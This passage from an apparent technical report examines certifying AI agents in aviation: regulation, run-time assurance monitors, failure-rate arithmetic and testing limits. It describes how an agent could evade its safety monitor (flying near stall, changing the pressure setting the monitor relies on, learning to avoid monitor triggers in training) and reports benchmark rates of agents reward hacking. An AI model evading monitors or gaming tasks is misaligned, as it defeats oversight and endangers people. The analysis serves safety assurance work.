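Without agreement between the FAA and EASA, a manufacturer may have to certify the same system twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues think the extra cost could rule out machine learning, and suggest joint pilot projects and mutually accepted special conditions. The agencies took a step in that direction in June 2026, at their annual safety conference in Virginia. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they agreed to harmonise approval routes for advanced technologies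 and to speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck systems, with regular reviews by their leaders. The published commitments do not mention AI, although EASA had released its draft on Level 3 only weeks before.

### How much notice applicants get

Manufacturers have complained for years that they can't tell what the FAA will want. The FAA's advisory subcommittee on aircraft safety repeated in a finding (FAA, 2023) that the industry needs a phased roadmap of AI guidance, and it objected to treating AI and autonomy as one subject. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA admitted that uncertainty about acceptable methods was a barrier to bringing products to market.

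Jon Damush, who heads the avionics company uAvionix, is more optimistic. He told the panel that Evans covered that the regulations contain a "skeleton key", the phrase "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator", which lets a company win approval for anything it can show to be safe. He is right that no American rule excludes an agent, whereas EASA treats general AI as beyond what it can currently certify. But the same phrase lets the FAA find any evidence insufficient, and a company must spend its money before it learns the FAA's decision.

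An issue paper is also a poor way to tell others what the FAA decided, because it belongs to one project. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would require the FAA to set criteria for when a question warrants an issue paper, turn settled issue papers into published policy, and give expected timelines for its answers. AVweb reports that the House transportation committee has approved an amended version and that a Senate version left committee in July. The House bill contains no provisions on certifying AI.

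The bill could still help AI applicants. If the FAA turned the Collins agreement into published policy, the next company with a network that imitates a known calculation would know what to submit. The bill would do less for the maker of an agent, who has no settled issue paper to work from. The timelines in the bill's original text also exclude complex issues that the FAA, in its sole judgment, finds to present an unsafe condition, and it seems likely to find one in an agent with access to the controls.

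Large manufacturers don't want a special rule for AI. *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, from the Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade body, asks regulators to judge the whole system, leave the model unregulated, and set no higher safety requirements for AI than for conventional equipment with the same risk. It also asks them to leave bias and discrimination out of aviation rules, whereas EASA includes ethics. To harmonise rules, the association wants regulators to recognise one another's findings, and it warns against a "global race to the bottom".

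The association's demand for equal requirements is reasonable for the safety target, since a catastrophic failure is as bad whether a neural network or a valve caused it. The association also says that current certification will be "largely suitable" for learned AI. The FAA agrees about the rules but says in its roadmap that the existing guidance on software and complex hardware is not adequate for learned systems. Showing that learned AI is equally safe may therefore take different evidence, and possibly more of it.

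### The easier route for drones

The FAA accepts more risk from a small drone than from an airliner. In the roadmap, it suggests that Level D may be enough for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control of a small drone. On an airliner, such a system would normally be Level A. The agency therefore sees drones as a good place to gain early experience with AI.

Section 927 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 gives the FAA a quick way to waive any regulation for certain drone flights. In April 2026 the FAA said how it would use this power (Mondaq, 2026). Unlike applicants for an ordinary exemption, applicants for this waiver need not show that their flights benefit the public. They must meet at least one of four criteria: the operation has little public impact, it is rare but valuable (such as disaster relief), it is a new kind of operation, or a waiver would lead to a safer result.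 They must also submit a safety case, which the FAA judges by the same standard as an exemption: the flights must either not adversely affect safety or be as safe as the rule would make them.

The FAA used this power in November 2026 for a flight from the Louisiana coast to a Shell platform in the Gulf. According to dpa-AFX's *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026), Skyways may fly its autonomous V2 aircraft beyond the operator's sight to inspect a pipeline route and simulate a delivery. The approval covers an operation rather than a design, much like the FAA's licenses for rocket launches.

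A general rule for such flights is close. In August 2025 the Department of Transportation proposed Part 108, which would allow drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds with payload, about as much as a loaded two-seat light aeroplane, to fly up to 400 feet above the ground (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*). According to National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights*, the proposal moves responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation that runs the flights, which would ease the problem of finding a pilot in command for a machine that flies itself. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the final rule was still under federal review, with a deadline of 7 December.

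An agent that acts without human approval could well make its first legal American flights this way. The FAA weighs a drone's size, weight and speed, how close it flies to airports and towns, and whether it flies over people. Only one factor, "operational capability", comes close to covering how the software makes decisions. That is sensible for a flight over open water, where a bad decision means losing a drone. But because much of the safety comes from the empty sea, a hundred successful trips to an oil platform would be weak evidence that the same agent is safe over a city. To learn more, the operator would have to record every choice the agent made, including the harmless ones, and have experienced pilots judge them.

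## Can a simple monitor make an unpredictable agent acceptable?

When a drone flies over a city rather than empty sea, something on board has to limit the harm a bad decision can do. The usual proposal is run-time assurance, which has four parts. An untrusted function, such as an AI agent, normally controls the aircraft. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is getting close to a limit, a backup can keep it safe, and a switch gives control to either the untrusted function or the backup. EASA's delegated oversight is a version of the same idea.

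Engineers have to show that the monitor, the backup and the switch work, but not that the agent is right. Those three parts can be simple enough for written requirements, tracing and tests. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace this design to 1998, when researchers proposed a "Simplex" architecture for safely upgrading control software while it was running.

### The industry standard

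The main standard is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, first published in 2017. ASTM approved the current edition, F3269-21, in July 2021 and still lists it as active. The ASTM committee wrote it for drones but says it may suit some systems on crewed aircraft.

The standard allows almost anything as the untrusted function, including machine learning and off-the-shelf parts whose source code nobody can inspect. It also adds a fifth part, an input manager, which checks data before the monitor and the backup use them. The input manager might reject a compass heading of 400 degrees, or compare several sensors to find one that disagrees with the rest.

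Designers set an inner and an outer limit. When the aircraft crosses the inner limit, the backup takes over and tries to bring it back inside. Once it is back, the monitor may return control to the untrusted function. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, the system has failed.

For each backup, designers must also find all the operating conditions in which they can show beforehand that it keeps the aircraft safe. For each monitor, they must find the conditions in which it will detect trouble. The system may operate only in conditions covered by at least one backup and at least one monitor. If the only backup lands by camera in daylight, the agent is not allowed to fly at night, even if it flies well then.

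An agent can have a lower assurance level if a monitor, backup and switch are there to handle its failures. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, those three parts need the level that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed, which is Level A if its failure could be catastrophic. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that this benefit disappears if the monitor relies on the function it monitors. Suppose a camera network finds other aircraft and an agent steers around them. A monitor that checks the separation needs to know where the other aircraft are. If the network is its only source, the network needs the same assurance level as the monitor.

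Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, tried the method on paper for NASA and the FAA. They assigned a low assurance level to the highly automated control software of an electric aircraft that lands vertically, and a high level to the monitor, the switch and a simpler backup control mode. They concluded that the result was as safe as the conventional approach and that the method stays largely within accepted means of compliance. But they assumed that a highly trained pilot would fly the backup mode. It would not work for the pilots with little training whom they expected operators to use later, let alone for an aircraft with nobody aboard.

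The FAA later published a more cautious assessment, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), the final report of a project it funded from 2021 to 2024. The project assessed run-time assurance alongside other methods for verifying AI and handling contingencies. The report still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring.

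### The condition the backup must meet

Above all, the backup must be able to keep the aircraft safe from every state in which the monitor leaves the agent in control.

Formally, let S be the set of safe states, where a state includes height, speed, attitude, fuel and anything else that matters. Let M be the set of states in which the monitor lets the agent continue, and let τ be the time needed to detect a problem and switch to the backup. Then from every state in M, whatever the agent commands during τ, the aircraft must stay in S until the backup takes over and at all times afterwards.

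The main attraction of the method is that the condition covers every command the agent could give, so designers do not need to predict what the agent will do. M also has to be smaller than S. An aeroplane descending fast 50 metres above the ground may still be in S because it has not hit anything yet, but it cannot be in M if no backup can stop the descent in time.

"At all times afterwards" is a strict requirement. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) defines the backup's region as the states from which the backup can perform correctly forever. A backup that can only circle over an airport does not qualify, because the aircraft will run out of fuel. The backup must also be able to land.

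Engineers can relax this restriction in two ways. They can let the main controller leave the backup's region if it first shows that doing so is safe, which moves work from design into flight. Or, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes, the system can calculate a safe escape path before each step and follow the latest stored path if it cannot find a new one. The backup controller then needs no prior proof, but the calculation must finish in time and correctly predict how the aircraft will move.

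### A worked example: avoiding the ground

An appendix to the ASTM standard applies the method to ground avoidance, which the F-16's Auto GCAS performs. The appendix treats the pilot as the untrusted function, because even a licensed pilot can become disoriented or pass out. An agent could take the pilot's place in the same design.

Suppose an aeroplane flown by an agent is descending at 20 metres a second. Detecting the danger and switching to the backup takes half a second, in which the aeroplane loses 10 metres. The backup then accelerates it upwards at 2 metres per second squared. Stopping the descent takes 10 seconds at an average speed of 10 metres a second, so the aeroplane loses another 100 metres. The monitor must therefore begin this process more than 110 metres above the ground. In general, for a descent speed *v*, a delay τ and an upward acceleration *a*, the height lost is *v*τ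 + *v*²/(2*a*).

| Descent speed | Lost during the delay | Lost during recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s (a normal approach) | 2 m | 3 m | 5 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 100 m | 110 m |
| 40 m/s | 20 m | 400 m | 420 m |

A fixed trigger height would be either too low for a steep dive or too high for a normal approach, so the monitor has to recalculate it continuously.

The margin on top of the 110 metres has to allow for the agent pushing down during the half-second delay. If it does so at 2 metres per second squared, the descent speed reaches 21 metres a second and the total rises to about 121 metres. The margin also has to allow for rising ground. At a forward speed of 100 metres a second over terrain that rises 5 metres in every 100, the aeroplane closes on the ground at 25 metres a second instead of 20, and the total is 169 metres even without the extra push. Errors in the height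 reading and the terrain map require further margin.

The agent could also defeat the monitor by flying too slowly. Near its stalling speed, an aeroplane cannot produce the upward acceleration that the formula assumes. A monitor that checks only height and descent speed would then permit a state from which the aeroplane cannot recover, so it has to check airspeed too.

### What the monitor does to the failure rate

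Suppose the agent gives an unsafe command once in 10,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses one unsafe command in 100,000. If the two fail independently, an unsafe command gets through once in a billion hours (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹), which is at the limit for a catastrophic failure on a large aeroplane. This assumes that the backup always works. If it failed once in 10,000 times it was needed, accidents from that cause alone would occur once in 100 million hours, ten times too often.

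Now suppose that 1% of the unsafe commands have a cause that also keeps the monitor from detecting them. Those commands all get through, at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about once in a million hours, which is a thousand times the limit. A better monitor would barely change this rate, because nearly all of the remaining accidents come from the shared cause. To get back to about one in a billion hours, the designers would have to reduce the shared fraction from one in 100 to about one in 100,000.

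Besides a shared sensor, the cause could be an error in a terrain map or a mistaken assumption in the requirements. Training can also be a cause. If developers train an agent in a simulator with the monitor running, and penalise it whenever the monitor intervenes, it may learn to avoid the monitor's triggers without learning to avoid danger. Its remaining mistakes would then be concentrated in situations where the monitor doesn't detect the danger.

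A research design for the FAA shows how hard it is to make learned systems independent. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras feed three networks, and the flight management system reports a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row. The three cameras protect against one dirty lens but may not protect against darkness, because the network the team studied had about four to six times the error at night that it had in other conditions. If all three networks learned from the same images, they could agree on the same wrong answer.

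The arithmetic also weakens a benefit that ASTM lists for the standard, which is that companies can upgrade the untrusted function after certification with few changes to the approval. That would suit language models, since their makers replace them often. But the figure of one unsafe command in 10,000 hours applies only to a particular version. If the next version gives unsafe commands ten times as often, the overall rate also rises tenfold. A company that wanted to change agents freely would have to assume a worst case, perhaps an unsafe command every hour, and then the monitor could miss only one unsafe command in a billion. A mathematical proof that the monitor and backup meet the condition above could support such a claim for their logic, but it would not cover hardware faults or errors in the model of the aircraft.

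### A monitor that lists every mistake in advance

For one kind of function, engineers can find every mistake before the aircraft flies. In the collision-avoidance "safety nets" of Christensen and colleagues, a small table corrects the networks' errors, serving as both monitor and backup.

The team used 40 small networks for turns, covering about 2.2 million situations, and nine for climbs and descents, covering about 36 million. On average, the networks were right in 99.65% of turn cases and 97.77% of climb and descent cases, which leaves roughly 7,500 and 800,000 cases for the tables. The complete systems take up about 5 megabytes for turns and 223 for climbs and descents. Each answer took less than 50 millionths of a second on an ordinary desktop processor, while the real system needs one answer a second.

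The team trained and tested the networks on the same data, which learning assurance normally forbids. This makes sense here because the networks only have to memorise a known table, so there are no unseen entries. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets EASA's generalisation objectives with certainty, whereas other applicants can offer only statistical evidence. Even a poor network would meet them, though it would need a larger table.

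The guarantee covers only the listed situations, though. In flight, the program rounds each measurement to the nearest listed value. The bearing of the other aircraft has 41 listed values, about 9 degrees apart on average. The original tables interpolate between values instead, and an earlier study of safety nets proved that the answers were correct across whole regions. The test system also fixes both aircraft at 200 feet a second, about 120 knots, while the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. At a similar level of detail, the full system for turns would have about 1.2 billion situations per network, compared with 54,000 in the study.

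No table lists the right action for an agent in every situation, so its monitor has to check whether the agent stays within limits. After a project on certifying machine learning, the aerospace research cooperative AVSI left open the question of when a Simplex monitor cannot work. Four kinds of cases stand out.

### Where there is no backup

The backup on some drones is simply to stop flying. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone whose monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, so that it comes down away from people. Automatic flight-termination systems on rockets work the same way. This is possible because nobody is on board, so the safe set concerns only people on the ground.

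Passenger aircraft need a backup that ends with a safe landing, and in some phases of flight none is available. By the calculation above, the ground-avoidance backup can stop the descent on a normal approach from as low as about 5 metres. Below that height, a different monitor has to judge whether the aeroplane is landing properly. After touchdown, there may be too little runway left to take off again.

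For the runway alignment system, Paul and colleagues rate both the loss of steering and wrong steering as catastrophic. Switching the AI off is therefore no safer than leaving it on, unless something else can steer. Their design includes a filter that blocks images unlike the training data, but if it blocks the images from all three cameras, the aircraft has no steering information. They also note that when a network processes an ordinary image it has not seen before, nobody can usually tell at run time whether its output is right. They consider a version with no human involved, EASA's Level 3B, in which nobody could take over steering after a failure announcement.

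A conventional way to find the centreline, such as a radio beam, would provide a backup, but the case for using the AI is weaker at airports with such equipment.

### Switching when nothing is wrong

A monitor that triggers earlier will catch more unsafe commands, but it will also interrupt more safe ones. Suppose it switches needlessly once in 100 hours. If the agent gives an unsafe command once in 10,000 hours, there will be about 100 needless switches for every useful one. If one needless switch in a million causes a crash, perhaps by pulling the aeroplane up into other traffic, the monitor will cause a crash every 100 million hours. That is ten times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures, even if the agent never makes a mistake. MCAS caused its accidents this way, by acting on a false reading when the aircraft was flying normally.

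The ASTM standard requires designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate, prevent rapid switching back and forth, and avoid harmful jolts when control changes.

Another option is a filter, which adjusts the agent's commands gradually as the aircraft nears a limit. One method uses a control barrier function, a mathematical measure of the remaining margin, and caps the rate at which the margin can shrink in proportion to its size. If the cap is half the margin per second, the aircraft may approach the limit at up to 20 metres a second when it is 40 metres away, but at no more than 5 metres a second when it is 10 metres away. At zero margin, it may not move any closer. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies this method to the VISTA F-16, a fighter modified for research. A filter intervenes less abruptly than a switch, but it does not correct a bad plan, so the agent could keep the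 aircraft at the limit for minutes, with no margin for a gust of wind.

### Choices that are safe but wrong

A monitor can supervise some of an agent's decisions as well as its control movements. For example, it can guard against running out of fuel much as it guards against hitting the ground. Suppose an aircraft has 600 kilograms of fuel, burns 300 an hour, must land with 150 in reserve and flies at 400 kilometres an hour. It can stay in the air for an hour and a half, so a usable airport must lie within 600 kilometres. If the agent is about to fly out of range of every usable airport, the monitor can make it turn back. The monitor needs weather reports and runway notices, because an airport closed by fog no longer counts.

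NASA researchers have tried a broader version on drones. Ancel et al. (2022) describe a monitor that runs independently of the autopilot, estimates several kinds of risk during the flight and predicts when the aircraft will break a constraint. It can then select from a set of prepared contingencies, change the autopilot's mode and send the remote operator the reason. Ancel et al. (2024) report flight tests of this approach for autonomous drones in cities.

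Such a monitor can still allow a poor diversion. If a passenger has a stroke, for example, the agent might choose an airport 50 minutes away instead of one 20 minutes away near a hospital. If the route is clear of terrain, the runway is long enough and there is plenty of fuel, no limit triggers a switch. To reject this choice, the monitor would need a rule for ranking airports. If engineers could write a complete rule, the aircraft could follow it, as Autoland does, and would not need an agent for that choice.

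A poor diversion could still count as a hazardous failure if it led to one passenger's death, and so require Level B, which the first edition of ARP6983 will not cover.

### Acting through messages and plans

The architecture assumes that the backup can correct the agent's action after the monitor detects it. That works for a descent, because the aeroplane takes time to reach the ground, but not for a message. If an agent wrongly tells a controller that its aircraft has left the runway, the controller may clear another aircraft to land. The first aircraft has crossed no physical limit for the monitor to detect, and its backup cannot retract the message.

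The monitor would have to check each message before the agent sends it. Conventional software can check "runway vacated" against the aircraft's satellite position. It cannot easily check a message like "we can accept the shorter runway if the wind holds", because that requires understanding the language and the aircraft's situation. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* warns that a monitor's decision logic may itself need machine learning, which would make it at least as hard to assure as the original function. Designers can avoid this by limiting the agent to fixed message formats whose contents software can verify, but the agent could then no longer negotiate an unusual request with a controller.

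An agent with software tools could also change the data that its monitor uses. Pressure altimeters need the local air pressure, which crews usually receive by radio and enter. Without a crew, the agent might do this. Near sea level, an error of 10 hectopascals shifts the indicated height by about 80 metres, most of the 110 metres in the ground-avoidance example. If the monitor uses the same setting, it will switch too late, and the agent will have caused both the danger and the failure to detect it in time.

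The ASTM standard guards against part of this. The switch must take instructions only from the monitor, and the input manager must check every value the monitor uses. A wrong pressure setting can still look plausible, so the monitor would also need a separate source of height, such as a radar altimeter. Designers would need a similar independent source for every other setting that the agent can change and the monitor uses.

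## How much testing would show that an agent is safe enough?

The calculation for monitors depends on how often the agent gives an unsafe command. Running the agent for a long time and counting unsafe commands can measure rates like one in 10,000 hours, but not the much lower rates that authorities require for catastrophic failures.

### What a clean record proves

If an agent's failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it controls aircraft for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Statisticians usually rule out every rate that would produce this result less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, or about 3. After T hours without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/T per hour.

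After 3,000 hours without a failure, about a year's flying for one busy aeroplane, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 hours are too few to show it. The table gives the failure-free hours needed for each safety target and the time a fleet would take to fly them at 3,000 hours per aircraft a year.

| Target per flight hour | Clean hours needed | 100 aircraft | 10,000 aircraft |
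|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (major) | 300,000 | 1 year | 4 days |
| 1 in 10,000,000 (hazardous) | 30 million | 100 years | 1 year |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 10,000 years | 100 years |

To show that an agent meets the limit for catastrophic failures, 33 fleets of 1,000 aeroplanes would have to fly their whole service lives without one. A single failure would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/T and the flying time required to 4.7 billion hours. Passengers would be on board while this evidence was being collected.

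The classic case against this kind of testing is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. They set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter per hour than the limit in the table. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies, and with ten the expected wait would be 114,000 years.

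They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they reanalysed, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

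The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine their outputs by vote. Like a monitor and an agent, the versions must fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independent mistakes would explain. They also showed that nobody can confirm independence at the required level. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

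Authorities avoid this problem for conventional software by accepting evidence about how it was developed. The maker of an agent has less of that evidence, and so is likely to rely on testing for the claims that testing is least able to support.

### Starting from other evidence

The 3/T limit doesn't account for what engineers knew before the test began. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge, because an assessor starts with a stated belief and revises it as evidence arrives. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) worked out how much this helps with self-driving cars.

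An assessor who has seen few or no failures can get a favourable result by choosing a convenient starting belief. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for only one statement, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal, and then assume the least favourable starting belief consistent with it. With no failures, that belief places the remaining 10% of the probability on a failure rate barely worse than the one the assessor wants to claim, because those two rates are the hardest to tell apart by testing.

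In one example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than American human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Testing has to show only that the car is as safe as those drivers. The standard method requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the 100-times goal needs 69 million, and one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

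The difference comes from the starting odds. At 90% confidence, the odds that the car is bad are 1 to 9. At 95% they are 1 to 19, so the clean miles have to cut the odds roughly in half. The doubtful assessor starts at 9 to 1 and needs a 171-fold cut to reach the same 1 to 19.

Under the same formula, an assessor who is 90% confident that failures occur at most once in 100 billion hours would need about 755 million failure-free hours to show that an agent meets the aviation limit. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft would need 25 years of flying instead of 100. An assessor who was already 95% confident would need no test flights. The result depends mostly on the starting belief, and Zhao and colleagues describe how to justify one strong enough for such targets as an unsolved problem. They suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For an agent,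 that confidence would come mostly from the monitor and the backup rather than the agent itself.

After a failure, the method also requires more miles than a Bayesian analysis that begins by treating every rate as equally likely. To support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one fatality, the confident assessor needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under that analysis.

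Testing becomes practical when failures would do less harm. Zhao and colleagues consider a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs and must fail less than once in 1,000 miles. An assessor who was already confident in the vehicle would accept fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under the basic limit. By the same formula, a claim of one failure in 100,000 flight hours needs about 75,000 failure-free hours instead of 300,000, if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the true rate is 100 times lower. A fleet of 100 drones could complete the 75,000 hours by flying 750 each.

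Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that, for software in general, only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014) adds in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring reliability is practical only in some cases, so a standard is unlikely to require it. Developers who only follow the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk in cases where measurement is practical.

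### Counting emergencies instead of hours

A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet Butler and Finelli's target. They found that testing would take only 16 days if a program received one input a month and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second. They set this exception aside because a flight-control system can't run that slowly.

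But some agents would act that rarely. Suppose an agent takes over only after a loss of cabin pressure, and that this happens once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep fatal mistakes to one in a billion hours, the agent can make a fatal mistake in at most one emergency out of 10,000 (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹). By the 3/T rule, counting emergencies instead of hours, showing this takes 30,000 simulated emergencies without a fatal mistake. If each one takes an hour to run, 1,000 computers could finish them in 30 hours.

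Butler and Finelli warned that somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right. A computer can recognise a crash or an empty fuel tank, while it takes experienced pilots to recognise a poor but survivable diversion. Reviewing 30,000 cases at ten minutes each would take them 5,000 hours, which is expensive but possible.

The calculation is valid only if the agent, like Autoland, has no access to the controls outside emergencies. If it is connected throughout the flight, the hours without an emergency count too. The simulated emergencies must also resemble real ones in kind and frequency, so engineers need a way to sample the operational design domain.

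### Sampling and covering the declared domain

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI by sampling. First, an authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate. A tester then estimates the system's failure probability and compares it with the limit, without having to inspect the model.

The tester starts with an image the network classifies correctly and makes many copies with random disturbances, such as glare. For each copy, the tester records the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, the tester can use it to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did in the sample. The tester repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds an error margin.

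These estimates came within 1% of the exact answer on collision-avoidance networks of 300 units, which are small enough that the exact answer can be calculated. The estimates took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours. Levy and Perl also describe how the method would apply to a car's emergency braking, using aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, but they report no measured failure rate for it.

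The method falls far short of that target. Levy and Perl calculate the error margin with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, it requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, or 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. Counting failures instead would take 4.6 billion images without a failure. The bell curve is also least reliable for events this rare, since an event with a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average and the sample contains nothing near it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow region of dangerous behaviour, and that the method may then certify an unsafe system.

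Another problem is that language models' scores often do not follow a bell curve, which voids the formal guarantee. In one check with random typing errors, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact figures. An authority could find that encouraging, but it would not replace the guarantee.

EASA requires test data to cover the whole operational design domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center check for this coverage by dividing the domain into small bins and seeing whether at least one test falls in each (*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, 2026).

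They tried this on a collision-avoidance system for climbs and descents. Its five inputs are the height difference (100 bins), the vertical speed of each aircraft (32 bins each), the seconds until the closest approach (60), and the system's previous advice (9). These make 55,296,000 combinations. They reduced the number to 192,000 by keeping the other aircraft in level flight and leaving out the previous advice.

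They then removed situations that could not end in a near-collision. An aircraft that changes height at 3,200 feet a minute covers 533 feet in 10 seconds, so with 10 seconds left, two aircraft more than about 633 feet apart in height cannot come within 100 feet, the team's threshold for a near-collision. They also removed cases in which the aircraft were moving apart, which left 76,416 combinations.

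The team's earlier simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data but covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. The simulations had a different purpose, so the low coverage isn't a flaw in them, but it shows that a huge number of tests can leave nearly all of a domain unexplored. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

Stefani and colleagues stress that a covered bin means only that someone ran a test there. The flare network that pushed the nose down at 22 feet gives the correct command at 28 feet. With bins 10 feet wide, one test at 28 feet would cover the bin from 20 to 30 feet, and the network would pass despite its error at 22 feet.

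### Histories, surprises and updates

Stefani and colleagues could leave out the previous advice because they wanted to cover the geometry of encounters. An agent's earlier actions are much harder to leave out. Its choice of airport may depend on a weather report it read two hours ago, a message it misunderstood, and its own notes on both, so two agents in identical aircraft at the same place could choose differently. The bins would have to cover histories as well as positions, and nobody has a natural way to divide conversations into bins.

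The 3/T limit also assumes a constant failure rate, but an agent's rate may rise over a long flight as its records grow. Butler and Finelli noted that a rate that changes with time requires even more testing, because testers must measure it at each stage of a mission. If an agent keeps its memory between runs, one mistake may also make the next more likely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this by adding a second unknown, the chance that a run fails if the previous one failed. The assessor must then also state and justify how confident they are that failures cluster.

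Tests organised by type of emergency miss the emergencies nobody listed. Suppose unlisted situations make up one flight hour in a million, and the agent makes a fatal mistake in one of every 100 such hours. That adds one fatal failure per 100 million flight hours, ten times the limit, even if the agent handles every listed case perfectly. Excluding such situations from the domain would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

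Evidence from one version of a model may not count for the next. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testers to use the same version of the software that their claim covers. If a supplier replaced the model every three months, a fleet of 10,000 aircraft would fly 7.5 million hours on each version. Even without a failure, those hours would show only that the failure rate was no higher than one in 2.5 million hours, which is 400 times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. The count of hours would then restart with the next version.

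Some evidence of safe operation from before a change may still count afterward. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes Bayesian methods that use this evidence, provided the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption is plausible for a small repair to conventional code, but a retrained language model may be better on average and worse in one rare situation. Zhao and colleagues warn that a good trend gives no protection if the latest change breaks it.

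### How often current agents break rules

Several organisations now measure how often general-purpose AI agents break the rules of a task. Gray Swan (2026), an AI safety company, launched a public tracker on 1 December. One of its tests covers reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. An aviation equivalent would be an agent that marks a checklist item complete without performing the check.

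According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating rate of 11% for Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, examined older models in cybersecurity tests and warns that its counts are lower limits, because the language model that reviews the runs may miss cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates such as 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs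 each. Even zero violations in 475 runs would show only that a model's rate was probably below 0.6% per run.

The best agent's 0.8% rate and aviation's one-in-a-billion limit measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show how far the agent is from meeting the limit. The tracker's rate is per test run, in scenarios designed to test for loophole-seeking. Aviation's limit is per flight hour of ordinary flying and counts only catastrophic outcomes.

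Converting a rate per test into fatal failures per flight hour also requires knowing how often such a loophole comes up in flight and how often exploiting it would be fatal. If a loophole comes up once in 10,000 hours and exploiting it is fatal one time in 100, a rate of 0.8% gives eight fatal failures in a billion hours. If it comes up every hour, the figure is 10,000 times higher. The tracker measures neither number, so an applicant would have to find both for the particular aircraft and agent. The results are still relevant, because an authority that knows an agent takes forbidden shortcuts in one test out of 125 has little reason to start out highly confident in it.

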